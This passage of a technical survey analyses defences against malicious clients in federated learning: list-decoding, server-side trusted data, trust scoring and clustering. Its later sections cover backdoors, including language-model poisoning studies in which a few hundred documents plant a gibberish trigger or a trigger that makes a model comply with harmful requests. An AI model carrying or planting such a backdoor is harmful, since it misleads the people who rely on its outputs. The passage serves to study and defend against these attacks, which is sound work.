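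This is the two-scenario argument from the section on redundancy, but here even complete agreement among benign clients would not help. In each scenario, the benign clients' losses are identical to one another, and so are the attackers' losses.

If the second group reports a minimum at 1,000 instead of 1, the unavoidable error grows from 0.5 to 500. A finite bound is possible only if something limits how far the attackers can pull the solution. Label flipping in softmax regression, for example, has such a limit, and Peng and colleagues' bound for plain averaging holds there even with a malicious majority.

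Attackers with a larger majority can imitate several honest groups at once. If 20% of the clients are benign, the other 80% can form four groups of the same size, each with its own solution. The server then has five equally credible solutions. To get past this limit, it must either return more than one model or use information the attackers cannot forge.

### Returning a list of models

The idea of returning several answers comes from error-correcting codes. When a message contains too many errors to identify the original, a decoder can still return a short list that includes it. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) helped establish this approach, called list-decodable learning, for data that are mostly unreliable. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to federated learning. In the example with ten clients, the server could return both 0 and 1, and one of them would be right.

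LiD-FL's server stores a list of $q$ models and repeats five steps:

1. It picks one model and one client at random and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A malicious client may return anything.
3. The server applies the update and adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models.
4. Every client receives the whole list. Benign clients vote for the model with the lowest loss on their own validation data, and malicious clients vote as they like.
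5. The server discards the model with the fewest votes.

A model that gets more than $1/(q+1)$ of the votes is safe, because some other model must have fewer. If all benign clients, a fraction $\gamma=h/n$ of the total, vote for the same model, it survives when $\gamma>1/(q+1)$. A list of $q=\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$ models satisfies this condition, so the list needs two models when 40% of clients are benign and five when 20% are. The server must know a lower bound on $\gamma$ to choose $q$.

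Liu and colleagues prove convergence for clients whose data come from the same distribution and whose losses are $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex. Each client takes one local step with the learning rate $1/L$, and the gradient noise has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$. Benign clients can estimate any model's loss to within $\nu$ with probability $p$. If $\delta$ is the chance that a vote goes wrong in a given round, then with probability at least $1-\delta T$ the list contains a model for which

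$$\mathbb E\,[F_H(w_T)-F_H^*]\;\le\;e^{-\gamma\mu T/(qL)}\,\bigl(F_H(w_0)-F_H^*\bigr)+\frac{q\,(4L\nu+\sigma^2)}{2\gamma\mu},$$

leaving out factors of $1-\delta$. The last term is an error floor, which disappears only if gradients and loss estimates are exact. The theorem therefore guarantees a gap, not exact recovery. Compared with training in which every client is benign, both the floor and the number of rounds needed are five times as large when 40% are benign, and 25 times as large when 20% are (own arithmetic).

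The proof also requires enough clients for a reliable vote, but it omits a square from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random events. Suppose 40% of the clients are benign, the list has two models, and each benign client ranks three candidates reliably with probability 0.95. To keep the chance of any bad vote in 1,500 rounds below 1%, the published formula requires 128 clients. With the square restored, it requires about 1,100. A list of five models would reduce that to 64 if the loss estimates were equally accurate, but would raise the floor (own arithmetic).

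Voting can also eliminate the benign-only solution when clients have different data. Suppose every client is benign, half have the loss $(w-1)^2$, the other half have $(w-5)^2$, and the three candidates are 1, 3 and 5. The benign-only solution is 3, but no client votes for it, so the server discards it (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues leave this case for future work.

The experiment compared LiD-FL with plain averaging, two kinds of median, and an average of length-limited updates. Its 35 clients classified handwritten characters from 62 classes. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across six attacks.

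| Malicious clients | LiD-FL, logistic regression | Best other rule | LiD-FL, neural network | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 24% | 74% | 5% |
| 60% | 55% | 2% | 71% | 1% |
| 80% | 49% | 1% | 58% | 1% |

LiD-FL's score is the accuracy of the best model in its final list, so the server does not have to identify that model for the comparison. In practice, each client would use its own data to choose a model from the list.

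With logistic regression and 60% of the clients sending random vectors, LiD-FL did worse than plain averaging. Plain averaging still reached 62% accuracy because random errors largely cancel, while LiD-FL, which learns from only one client per round, reached 55%. A variant that first combined similar updates reached 60%.

### Trusted data on the server

A server can use a small clean dataset to choose between two otherwise equally plausible groups of clients. If the loss on the server's own examples is lowest at 0.1, the server has good reason to prefer the clients whose minimum is at 0 to those whose minimum is at 1.

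FLTrust, proposed in 2020, became a common baseline for methods of this kind. It rescales every client update to the length of the server's own update. That length is zero at the minimum of the server's loss, so training stops there whatever the clients send. Suppose all clients are benign with their minimum at 0, the server's minimum is at 0.1, and training starts at 1. With small steps, FLTrust ends at 0.1 (own arithmetic). The server's trusted data protect the model from attackers, but their sampling error carries over into the trained model.

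Later methods score the clients' models by their loss on the trusted data. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server uses 2-means clustering to divide the losses into a low and a high group, then averages the models in the low group. 2-means clustering assigns each loss to the nearer of two group averages and then updates those averages.

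The theoretical argument treats a simpler version that keeps only the model with the lowest trusted loss. Let $F$ be the expected loss over the whole data distribution and $F_S$ the average loss on the trusted data. Assume that they never differ by more than $\tau$ and that at least one client is benign in each round. The chosen model has a trusted loss no higher than the average for the benign clients' models $w_{t+1}^{(i)}$. Switching from $F$ to $F_S$ and back costs at most $\tau$ each time, so

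$$F(w_{t+1})\;\le\;\frac1h\sum_{i\in H}F\bigl(w_{t+1}^{(i)}\bigr)+2\tau.$$

This bound no longer depends on the malicious models, however many there are. But the server can lose up to $2\tau$ in every round, so a gap remains. Kritharakis and colleagues state that $\tau$ is of order $1/M$ for $M$ trusted examples. Even for one fixed model, though, sampling error is usually of order $1/\sqrt M$, so halving it takes about four times as much trusted data (own arithmetic).

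Averaging the whole low-loss group also means that one attacker can get other malicious models into the average by submitting a model with a very high loss. Suppose five benign models have a trusted loss of 0.1, four malicious ones have a loss of 2, and a fifth malicious one has a loss of 100. The clustering puts the first nine in the low group, so the average includes four malicious models (own arithmetic). The experiments tested simpler attacks, with five attackers among ten clients that held similar data. Under label flipping, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.9%, compared with 67.0% without an attack and 31.8% for plain averaging under the same attack.

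*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) replaces the clustering with a greedy choice. The server ranks the models by trusted loss and starts with the best one. It then keeps adding the next best model to the average as long as this lowers the trusted loss. The resulting model does at least as well on the trusted data as any single benign client's model. The paper states that this leads to a bounded error in the gradient of $F$ but omits the theorem.

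That again allows a gap, and a single attacker can cause it. Suppose the benign-only solution is 0 and the loss on the trusted data is lowest at 0.1. An attacker that knows this can submit 0.1 in every round. FedGreed ranks that model first, and averaging it with any other raises the trusted loss, so the final parameter is 0.1 even if the other 99 clients are benign (own arithmetic).

In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and no attack, FedGreed's accuracy was about 65% when the clients' data differed mildly and 50% when it differed strongly. The table shows its accuracy in per cent under two attacks.

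| Malicious clients | Flipped labels, mild differences | Flipped labels, strong differences | Random noise, mild differences | Random noise, strong differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.16 | 43.52 | 63.35 | 10.15 |
| 5 | 61.56 | 37.55 | 61.62 | 10.07 |
| 8 | 52.47 | 17.42 | 32.75 | 10.21 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a benign client with very unusual data may barely lower the trusted loss in a round, so its model looks no better than a noisy one. This failure occurred even with a benign majority, when only three of the ten clients were attackers.

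### Scoring each client's step

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, a paper presented at the AAAI-26 conference, combine trust scores with a trial function, the average loss $\hat F$ on $N$ trusted examples. The server computes how much each client's gradient would lower this loss on its own:

$$\theta_i=\hat F(w_t)-\hat F(w_t-\eta g_i).$$

Clients with a positive score share the new weight in proportion to their scores. Bant blends this weight with the one from earlier rounds, so a benign client does not lose all its influence because of one unlucky batch of examples. Clients whose gradient would not lower the trial loss contribute nothing in that round. A second method, AutoBant, instead chooses the combination of weights that lowers the trial loss most.

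For AutoBant, the guarantee covers non-convex losses and requires only one benign client per round. Let $h$ be the smallest number of benign clients in any round. The proof assumes the $(G,B)$ condition for each benign client separately, with $B^2<1/12$, and an exact solution to the weight problem. If $\eta\le1/(13L)$, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\,(\hat F(w_0)-\hat F^*)}{\eta T}+\frac{6L\eta\sigma^2}{h}+3G^2+2\zeta(N).$$

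Here $\hat F^*$ is the lowest trial loss, and $\zeta(N)$ is the error from using a limited trial set, which falls roughly as $1/N$. More rounds reduce the first term and a smaller learning rate reduces the second, but $3G^2+2\zeta(N)$ remains. Bant has a similar bound for convex losses, with $4\zeta(N)$ in place of $2\zeta(N)$. Neither bound guarantees exact recovery, which would require identical minima among the benign clients, unlimited trusted data, and a loss with only one stationary point.

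The floor does not depend on the number of attackers, so these guarantees are most useful when there are many. The best possible rule without trusted data has a lower floor, $\kappa G^2$, if $B=0$ and fewer than 3/7 of the clients, about 43%, are malicious (own arithmetic).

The term $3G^2$ can correspond to a real error. In the example with the losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$, suppose the server's data resemble those of the first client. Once the model reaches 1, the second client's gradient would move it toward 5 and raise the trial loss, so that gradient gets no weight. Training ends at 1 instead of 3, even without an attacker (own arithmetic).

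Molodtsov and colleagues also found a mistake in the proof for Zeno, a 2019 method that scores updates in a similar way. The proof treats the trial loss of the new model as an unbiased estimate of its true loss. But the server used the same trial data to select that model, so the estimate can be too low.

The experiments included a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings from five hospitals. The server had only 100 trusted recordings, taken from a public dataset. Four of the five hospitals (80%) were malicious and sent a negative multiple of the average benign gradient. Under this attack, Bant scored 0.946 on the square root of sensitivity times specificity, compared with 0.953 without an attack, while FLTrust scored 0.061. The attack still had a noticeable effect on Bant's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and fell from 0.830 to 0.676.

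### What the clients add to the trusted data

A server with trusted data could ignore the clients and train on its own. Under the assumption behind loss-based clustering, this has a simple guarantee. Let $w_S$ minimise $F_S$ and let $w^*$ minimise $F$. Then

$$F(w_S)\le F_S(w_S)+\tau\le F_S(w^*)+\tau\le F(w^*)+2\tau.$$

Suppose that a benign client's local training removes at least a share $c$ of the remaining loss gap in each round. The inequality for the clustering method then limits the final gap to at most $2\tau/c$, which is never smaller than $2\tau$. If $c=0.1$, the guaranteed limit is $20\tau$ with clients and $2\tau$ without them (own arithmetic).

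A better proof could improve on $2\tau/c$ but could not remove the dependence on the trusted data. Suppose 100 clients each hold 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the clients have data centred on 0 and the other half on 0.1, and either half may be malicious. The 5,000 benign measurements would give their average with a standard error of about 0.014. The server's 100 trusted measurements have a standard error of 0.1, which is barely enough to tell which half is benign. In at least one of the two cases, any rule has at least a 31% chance of an error of 0.05 or more (own arithmetic).

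If the malicious group is centred on 1 instead, the server can almost always identify the right group from the trusted data. It can then use the trusted data only to choose the group and get the full precision of the 5,000 benign measurements. Clients are therefore most valuable when the trusted dataset is too small to train a good model but large enough for the server to recognise the attack. The hospital experiment probably fits, since 100 recordings are very few for training a neural network and each hospital held at least 10,000.

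The CIFAR-10 tests of clustering and FedGreed are less informative about this. In both, the server had 5,000 trusted images, about as many as an average client. When eight of the ten clients in the FedGreed test were malicious, the two benign clients would have had about 10,000 images between them (own arithmetic). A model trained on the server's 5,000 images would be the natural baseline, but the papers compare their methods with robust rules that use no trusted data.

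### Claims for any proportion of attackers

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports robust training with 90% malicious clients and seven kinds of attack at once. The server has a tiny clean dataset, copies it many times and requires every client to include the copies in its training. A properly trained model should be very confident about these examples, and a poisoned one should be less confident.

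Before federated training begins, the server simulates benign clients and known attacks. It compares each simulated model's confidence with that of a benign reference model and trains a classifier on the differences. During federated training, the server averages only the models the classifier accepts.

The method therefore assumes that an attack lowers a model's confidence on the shared examples. Because the server sends those examples to every client, an attacker could try to avoid this drop by training on them with the correct labels and corrupting only its other data. For MNIST, the shared set of 0.01% is seven images (own arithmetic), too few to include all ten digits. Being correct on seven images is weak evidence of how a model behaves on all others, and no result in the paper rules out such an attack.

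Jiang and colleagues assess "convergence performance" by comparing the accuracy of FedGuard and FedAvg when all clients are benign, which does not show convergence to the benign-only solution under attack. With 90% malicious clients and data that differed greatly between clients, FedGuard reached 92.93% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.28% for FedAvg without an attack. The shared images also change the training objective. With 100 copies of each, they make up about a quarter of a client's training examples if it has 2,000 images of its own (own arithmetic).

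One result is hard to explain. In a test with one benign client and seven attackers, the server never accepted a malicious model, and accuracy on MNIST was 84.82%. The stated data split puts almost all images of a digit on a single client, so by this report's arithmetic the benign client would be expected to hold only one or two of the ten digits. Training on that client's data and a few shared images would probably not produce a model this accurate.

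*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims in theory that convergence is possible under any proportion of malicious clients. The server has no clean data, but at least two specific clients are known to be benign. If two of the five clients at 0 are known to be benign, the server can reject the group at 1, as it could with trusted data.

EnCAgg reduces every gradient to the two dimensions in which the gradients vary most. It then links gradients within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and sets $\varepsilon$ from the distances between known benign clients. The server keeps the cluster closest to the known benign clients but removes members that are more than $3\varepsilon$ from every known benign client. It then clusters again to try to recover benign gradients that the first round missed, and averages the gradients that remain.

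The convergence analysis has two cases. For strong attacks, it assumes the filter removes every malicious gradient and keeps every benign one, so the poisoned run is identical to the benign-only run. The proof concludes that the benign gradient goes to zero, but for a neural network this does not determine the final model.

In subtle attacks, some malicious gradients pass the filter. The analysis derives a condition under which the server's combined gradient does not point against a combination of benign ones. This guarantee is weaker than convergence, because a gradient at a right angle to the correct direction also satisfies it but makes no progress. The condition becomes harder to meet as more malicious gradients pass the filter, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every proportion of attackers.

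Attackers can cause an error while staying within the permitted radius. Suppose the gradients are one-dimensional and the 40 benign clients' gradients average 0. One of these clients is known to be benign and sends exactly 0. Of the 60 attackers, five send $\varepsilon$, five send $2\varepsilon$ and 50 send $3\varepsilon$. Each group links to the next, and all are within the permitted radius of the known benign gradient. If the server keeps all 100 gradients, their average is $1.65\varepsilon$ instead of 0 (own arithmetic). The possible error shrinks only if the known benign clients' gradients become more alike.

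In experiments with the usual attacks and 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 80.4% and 81.5%, close to the 81.6% it reached without an attack. However, the malicious clients decided independently in each round whether to attack, so they also contributed honest gradients that a benign-only run would not have had.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows the filter and hides its changes in the dimensions that the filter ignores. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.51% when 10% of clients were malicious and 94.67% when 60% were, while no other method tested exceeded 77% at 60%. The theoretical guarantee against such an attack is much weaker, because the limit on the squared distance between an accepted malicious gradient and a benign one grows with the number of parameters. For 20 clients and a million parameters, the limit includes about 38 million times the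 variance in the second of the two dimensions that the filter examines (own arithmetic).

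## Neural networks, backdoors and poison that outlasts the attack

EnCAgg's proof does not show which model training will reach when the model is a neural network, because the benign loss then has many minima and its gradient is zero at all of them.

### Many solutions to the same problem

A tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ first by $a$ and then by $b$ predicts $abx$. If every benign example has $x=1$ and a correct answer of 1, the benign loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, and every point on the curve $ab=1$ is a minimum. The gradient is also zero at $(0,0)$, where the network predicts 0 for every input.

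With small steps, a benign-only run that starts at $(2,0)$ ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$, and one that starts at $(0,2)$ ends near $(0.49, 2.06)$ (own arithmetic). These two models have very different parameters but make the same predictions. Predictions on new inputs can differ too when the data leave some of a model's behaviour undetermined, as in the first section's example with two inputs that were always equal.

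A network therefore has a well-defined benign-only solution only if we also fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and the selection of clients, which researchers usually do with a random seed. Even then, a small disturbance early in training can lead the network to a different minimum that is just as good for everyone, so distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm.

A fair test would train several benign-only models and several poisoned ones with the same seeds, then compare:

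- the benign loss;
- predictions on clean inputs, counting how often two models disagree and not just how often each is wrong;
- predictions on attacked inputs, such as images that carry a trigger;
- the spread of all these results across seeds.

If benign-only models disagree with each other on 3% of clean inputs, a poisoned model that also disagrees with them on 3% shows no effect of the attack on clean inputs. It may still behave very differently on attacked inputs.

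The seed can also affect whether an attack works. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in a language model's tool calls. When the amount of poisoned data was near the threshold for success, the outcome depended on the seed, and the training loss did not indicate what it would be. If a backdoor works in one run out of three, a test with one poisoned run misses it 67% of the time, and a test with five misses it 13% of the time (own arithmetic).

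### A backdoor in a flat direction

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the input contains the trigger, so benign clients whose data never include the trigger get no training signal to correct it.

Suppose a model predicts $wx_1+vx_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 if the input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The benign clients have only the example $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ with the correct answer 0. The malicious clients hold the same example and one more, with $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and the answer 1. The two losses are

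$$F_H=\tfrac12w^2,\qquad F_M=\tfrac12w^2+\tfrac12(v-1)^2.$$

The benign loss is completely flat in $v$. Under plain averaging, the mixed objective is

$$F_\alpha=\tfrac12w^2+\tfrac\alpha2(v-1)^2,$$

which has its only minimum at $w=0$, $v=1$ for every positive $\alpha$. A benign-only run that starts at $v=0$ stays at $v=0$. The poisoned and benign-only models have the same benign loss and agree on every clean input, but on the input with the trigger one predicts 1 and the other 0.

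The malicious weight share affects only the speed of the attack, because each round multiplies the remaining distance $1-v$ by $1-\eta\alpha$. With $\eta=0.1$, $v$ reaches 0.9 after 114 rounds if $\alpha=0.2$, about 2,300 if $\alpha=0.01$ and about 230,000 if $\alpha=0.0001$ (own arithmetic).

A small penalty on the size of the parameters, which is common in training, makes the loss slightly curved in $v$. If the penalty is $0.001\,v^2/2$, training ends at

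$$v=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+0.001}.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$, this is 0.91. The attackers get halfway to their goal with a weight share of 0.001 (own arithmetic). The curvature of the penalty counteracts their pull, but the weight of the benign clients does not. The shift bound for strongly convex losses also allows a large shift here because it divides by the curvature.

A coordinate-wise median would stop the attack in this example because most clients send a slope of exactly 0 for $v$, but real gradients are noisy. Suppose 80 benign clients send values for $v$ that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 20 attackers always send $-1$. The median then averages about $-0.032$. With $\eta=0.1$, $v$ reaches 1 after just over 300 rounds, since nothing pulls it back (own arithmetic).

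*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) analyses this weakness in several defences. A median can point the wrong way whenever the benign gradient is smaller than the error in estimating it. FLTrust scores each update as a whole, so a malicious update can agree with the server's own update where the loss is steep and differ only where it is flat. Attackers can flatten the benign loss further with edge-case backdoors, which use unusual inputs that benign clients are unlikely to hold.

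### Requiring clients to agree

Wang and colleagues propose a method that uses the sign of each parameter's gradient. For every parameter, the server takes the absolute difference between the number of positive signs and the number of negative ones, then divides it by the number of clients. If the result is below a threshold, the server leaves the parameter unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the trimmed mean. A gradient's sign does not depend on its size, so a flat loss does not by itself weaken the test.

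In the noiseless example, the benign slopes for $v$ are all zero. With four attackers among 20 clients, the agreement is $4/20=0.2$, so a threshold of 0.6 would keep $v$ at its benign-only value (own arithmetic).

With noisy gradients, the rule reduces the risk but does not remove it. Suppose the trimmed mean drops four values at each end, for which the theorem sets the threshold at 0.6. At least 16 of the 20 clients' gradients must then have the same sign. If each benign client's gradient has the wrong sign 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 benign gradients does, which can be enough to move a trimmed mean used alone in the wrong direction. The combined rule moves in the wrong direction only if at least 12 of the 16 have the wrong sign, which practically never happens. But it moves in the right direction only when all 16 have the right sign, which happens in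 44% of rounds (own arithmetic).

In a completely flat direction, noise makes each benign sign equally likely to be positive or negative. At least 12 of the 16 then match the attackers' sign in about 3.8% of rounds, while all 16 have the opposite sign in only one round out of 65,536 (own arithmetic). The parameter therefore still drifts slowly towards the attackers' goal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that flatness can weaken their method by causing such sign errors, and note that more accurate gradients would help.

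Their convergence theorem gives a probability that the model ends close to the smallest convex region containing the benign clients' individual minima, but does not guarantee that it reaches the benign-only solution. For clients with minima at 1 and 5, that region includes every value between 1 and 5. "Close" means within $\sqrt d$ times the largest step in any one parameter, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The proven probability is the probability for one parameter raised to the power $d$, so 99.9999% for one parameter would become only 37% for a million (own arithmetic).

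The experiments tested edge-case backdoors with 100 clients. Attackers controlled 20% of the clients on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a Twitter sentiment classification task. Attack success is the percentage of backdoor inputs that received the attackers' label.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Twitter accuracy | Twitter attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.8% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 9.5% |
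| Plain averaging | 67.9% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.7% | 51.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% |
| FLTrust | 67.1% | 57.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Invariant aggregator | 67.7% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 29.6% |

On Twitter, the model trained with the trimmed mean was almost as accurate as the one trained without an attack, but its backdoor succeeded more often than under plain averaging. The invariant aggregator lowered attack success to 29.6%, but also lowered accuracy by several points. The appropriate baseline is 9.5%, the rate at which a model trained without an attack gives the attackers' label by mistake.

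Wang and colleagues suggest that text offers fewer patterns on which clients agree, since sentiment depends on the whole sentence.

### The number of poisoned examples

If a small malicious share only slows a backdoor down, the total number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The training was centralised, with no clients or aggregation.

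The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and measured how much less predictable the model's text became when they added the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

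Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The two-parameter model offers a possible explanation. After $T$ rounds that start from $v=0$,

$$v=1-(1-\eta\alpha)^T\approx1-e^{-\eta\alpha T}.$$

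The product $\alpha T$ is proportional to the number of poisoned examples the model has processed. With $\eta=0.1$, a share of 0.01 for 1,000 rounds and a share of 0.001 for 10,000 rounds both give $v\approx0.63$ (own arithmetic). In centralised training, extra clean data usually mean extra training steps, which do not undo the backdoor if the benign data do not oppose it.

In a federated system, adding benign clients instead dilutes the malicious updates within each round, and the number of rounds may stay the same. With 100 rounds, $v$ would reach 0.87 for $\alpha=0.2$ but only 0.10 for $\alpha=0.01$ (own arithmetic). The finding about a fixed number of documents therefore doesn't mean that a fixed number of malicious clients will succeed in a federation of any size.

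The threshold of 250 is also not universal. *SilentCall* found that, in a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the pattern in the 2025 study holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code.

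### Federated language models

Direct tests on federated language models are still scarce. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies backdoors that arise without malicious clients, when honest clients unknowingly train on poisoned data from public or crowd-sourced collections.

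Ten clients fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models for 100 rounds using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When 10% of one client's examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. When four clients had the same share of poisoned examples, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while accuracy on clean questions stayed fairly stable.

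Going from one affected client to four quadrupled the number of poisoned examples as well as raising their share, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters. A better test would keep that number fixed and add benign clients, once with the same number of rounds and once with proportionally more rounds.

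The spread of poisoned data across clients also affects how well defences work. Krum and a defence based on the frequency patterns of updates kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed above one half, so an honest majority does not protect the model if most honest clients hold a little of the same poisoned data. When all clients had some poisoned data, a 2% share was enough for more than 70% attack success without a defence.

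### After the attackers leave

Suppose the attackers stop taking part, and let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the poisoned model and a benign-only model after $t$ further rounds. Both models now follow the same benign updates. The difference between their gradients is $H_t\delta_t$, where the matrix $H_t$ contains the average curvature of the benign loss between the two models. One round therefore gives

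$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t-\eta H_t\delta_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex and $L$-smooth and $\eta\le1/L$, the difference shrinks as in the earlier proof on fading weights, so after $T$ rounds,

$$\|\delta_T\|\le(1-\eta\mu)^T\,\|\delta_0\|.$$

The damage shrinks geometrically, whatever its initial size. In a direction with constant curvature $\lambda$, each round multiplies the deviation by $1-\eta\lambda$. The table shows how many rounds it takes to remove 99% of the deviation with $\eta=0.1$ (my arithmetic).

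| Curvature of the benign loss | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 459 |
| 0.001 | about 46,000 |
| 0 | Never |

In the two-parameter example without a penalty, $v$ stays at 1 permanently after the attackers leave. With the penalty of 0.001, $v$ takes about 6,900 rounds to halve (own arithmetic).

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, observed such persistence in neural networks. They simulated 100 clients, five of them malicious, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In occasional rounds, all five malicious clients took part alongside five benign ones and tried to make the model misclassify a chosen image. The researchers measured $H_t\delta_t$, the benign clients' correction, after each attack. After the first attack it was 3.56, and the model recovered quickly. After the next nine it was between 0 and 0.07, and the misclassification persisted until the next attack.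 Robust rules could not remove the effect afterwards. With either the median or the trimmed mean, the effect of an attack on a single image lasted more than ten rounds.

In their defence, each benign client adds random noise during local training to the parameters where it estimates that its loss has little curvature. This removed the attack's effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five when their data differed, while reducing benign accuracy by less than 5%. For a single image, however, "removed" means that the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%, so the model may not have returned to the benign-only solution.

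The robustness theorem does not show such a return either. It gives a lower bound on the expected squared distance between the attack's effect just after the attack and its effect in a later round. A large distance could mean that the effect has shrunk, grown or changed direction. The proof also assumes that the effect stays above some minimum size in every round, and the bound increases with that minimum, so the theorem cannot show that the effect disappears.

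In the two-parameter example, adding zero-mean noise to $v$ would leave its expected value at 1, but its variance would keep growing (own arithmetic). The defence may work in networks because a backdoor depends on a combination of parameters that noise disrupts. Sun and colleagues also prove convergence to the minimum loss, but only for strongly convex losses, where ordinary benign training would remove the attack's effect anyway.

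Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a language model's output from English to German, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined slowly. Backdoors that had worked equally well at first faded at different rates, depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data.

### Starting again without the attackers

If the server identifies all the malicious clients, it can discard the model and retrain with the remaining clients. This produces a benign-only model by definition, but those clients have to repeat their training.

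Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce this cost by using stored updates from the poisoned run. The server cannot simply replay the benign updates, because the clients computed them for models that the attackers had already altered. It therefore corrects each one for the difference between the old model $\bar w_t$ and the new model $\hat w_t$:

$$\hat g_{i,t}=\bar g_{i,t}+\tilde H_{i,t}(\hat w_t-\bar w_t).$$

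Here $\bar g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s stored update, and $\tilde H_{i,t}$ approximates the curvature of its loss. To keep errors from building up, the clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

The theorem bounds the distance from $w_t$, the model that full retraining would have reached in the same round. It assumes that every client's loss is $\mu$-strongly convex and $L$-smooth, that the server uses FedAvg, and that it has detected all the malicious clients. If no estimated update is off by more than $M$ and $\eta\le\min(1/\mu,1/L)$, then, with $r=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$,

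$$\|\hat w_t-w_t\|\;\le\;r^t\,\|\hat w_0-w_0\|+\frac{1-r^t}{1-r}\,\eta M.$$

The first term shrinks geometrically and is zero if both runs start from the same parameters. The second leaves an error floor of about $2M/\mu$ when $\eta\mu$ is small. With $M=0.01$, the floor is about 0.02 for $\mu=1$ and 2 for $\mu=0.01$ (own arithmetic). If the estimates are perfect, the floor is zero and the method matches full retraining. As the loss becomes flatter, $\mu$ shrinks and the floor grows until the guarantee is useless. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks.

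FedRecover nevertheless worked on neural networks in experiments. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time, even though the server used a trimmed mean. Full retraining and FedRecover both reached a test error of 7% and an attack success rate of 1%, and FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. Replaying the stored updates without corrections produced models little better than random guessing.

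Cao and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean data held by the server. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and test error was much higher when the mix of digits in those images differed from that in the clients' data.

FedRecover remained about as accurate as full retraining even when the server missed some attackers or removed some honest clients, although with plain averaging it fell behind once the server missed 40% or more of the attackers. But full retraining in these cases differs from the benign-only run, because attackers who remain can poison the new model, and removing honest clients changes the loss that training minimises.
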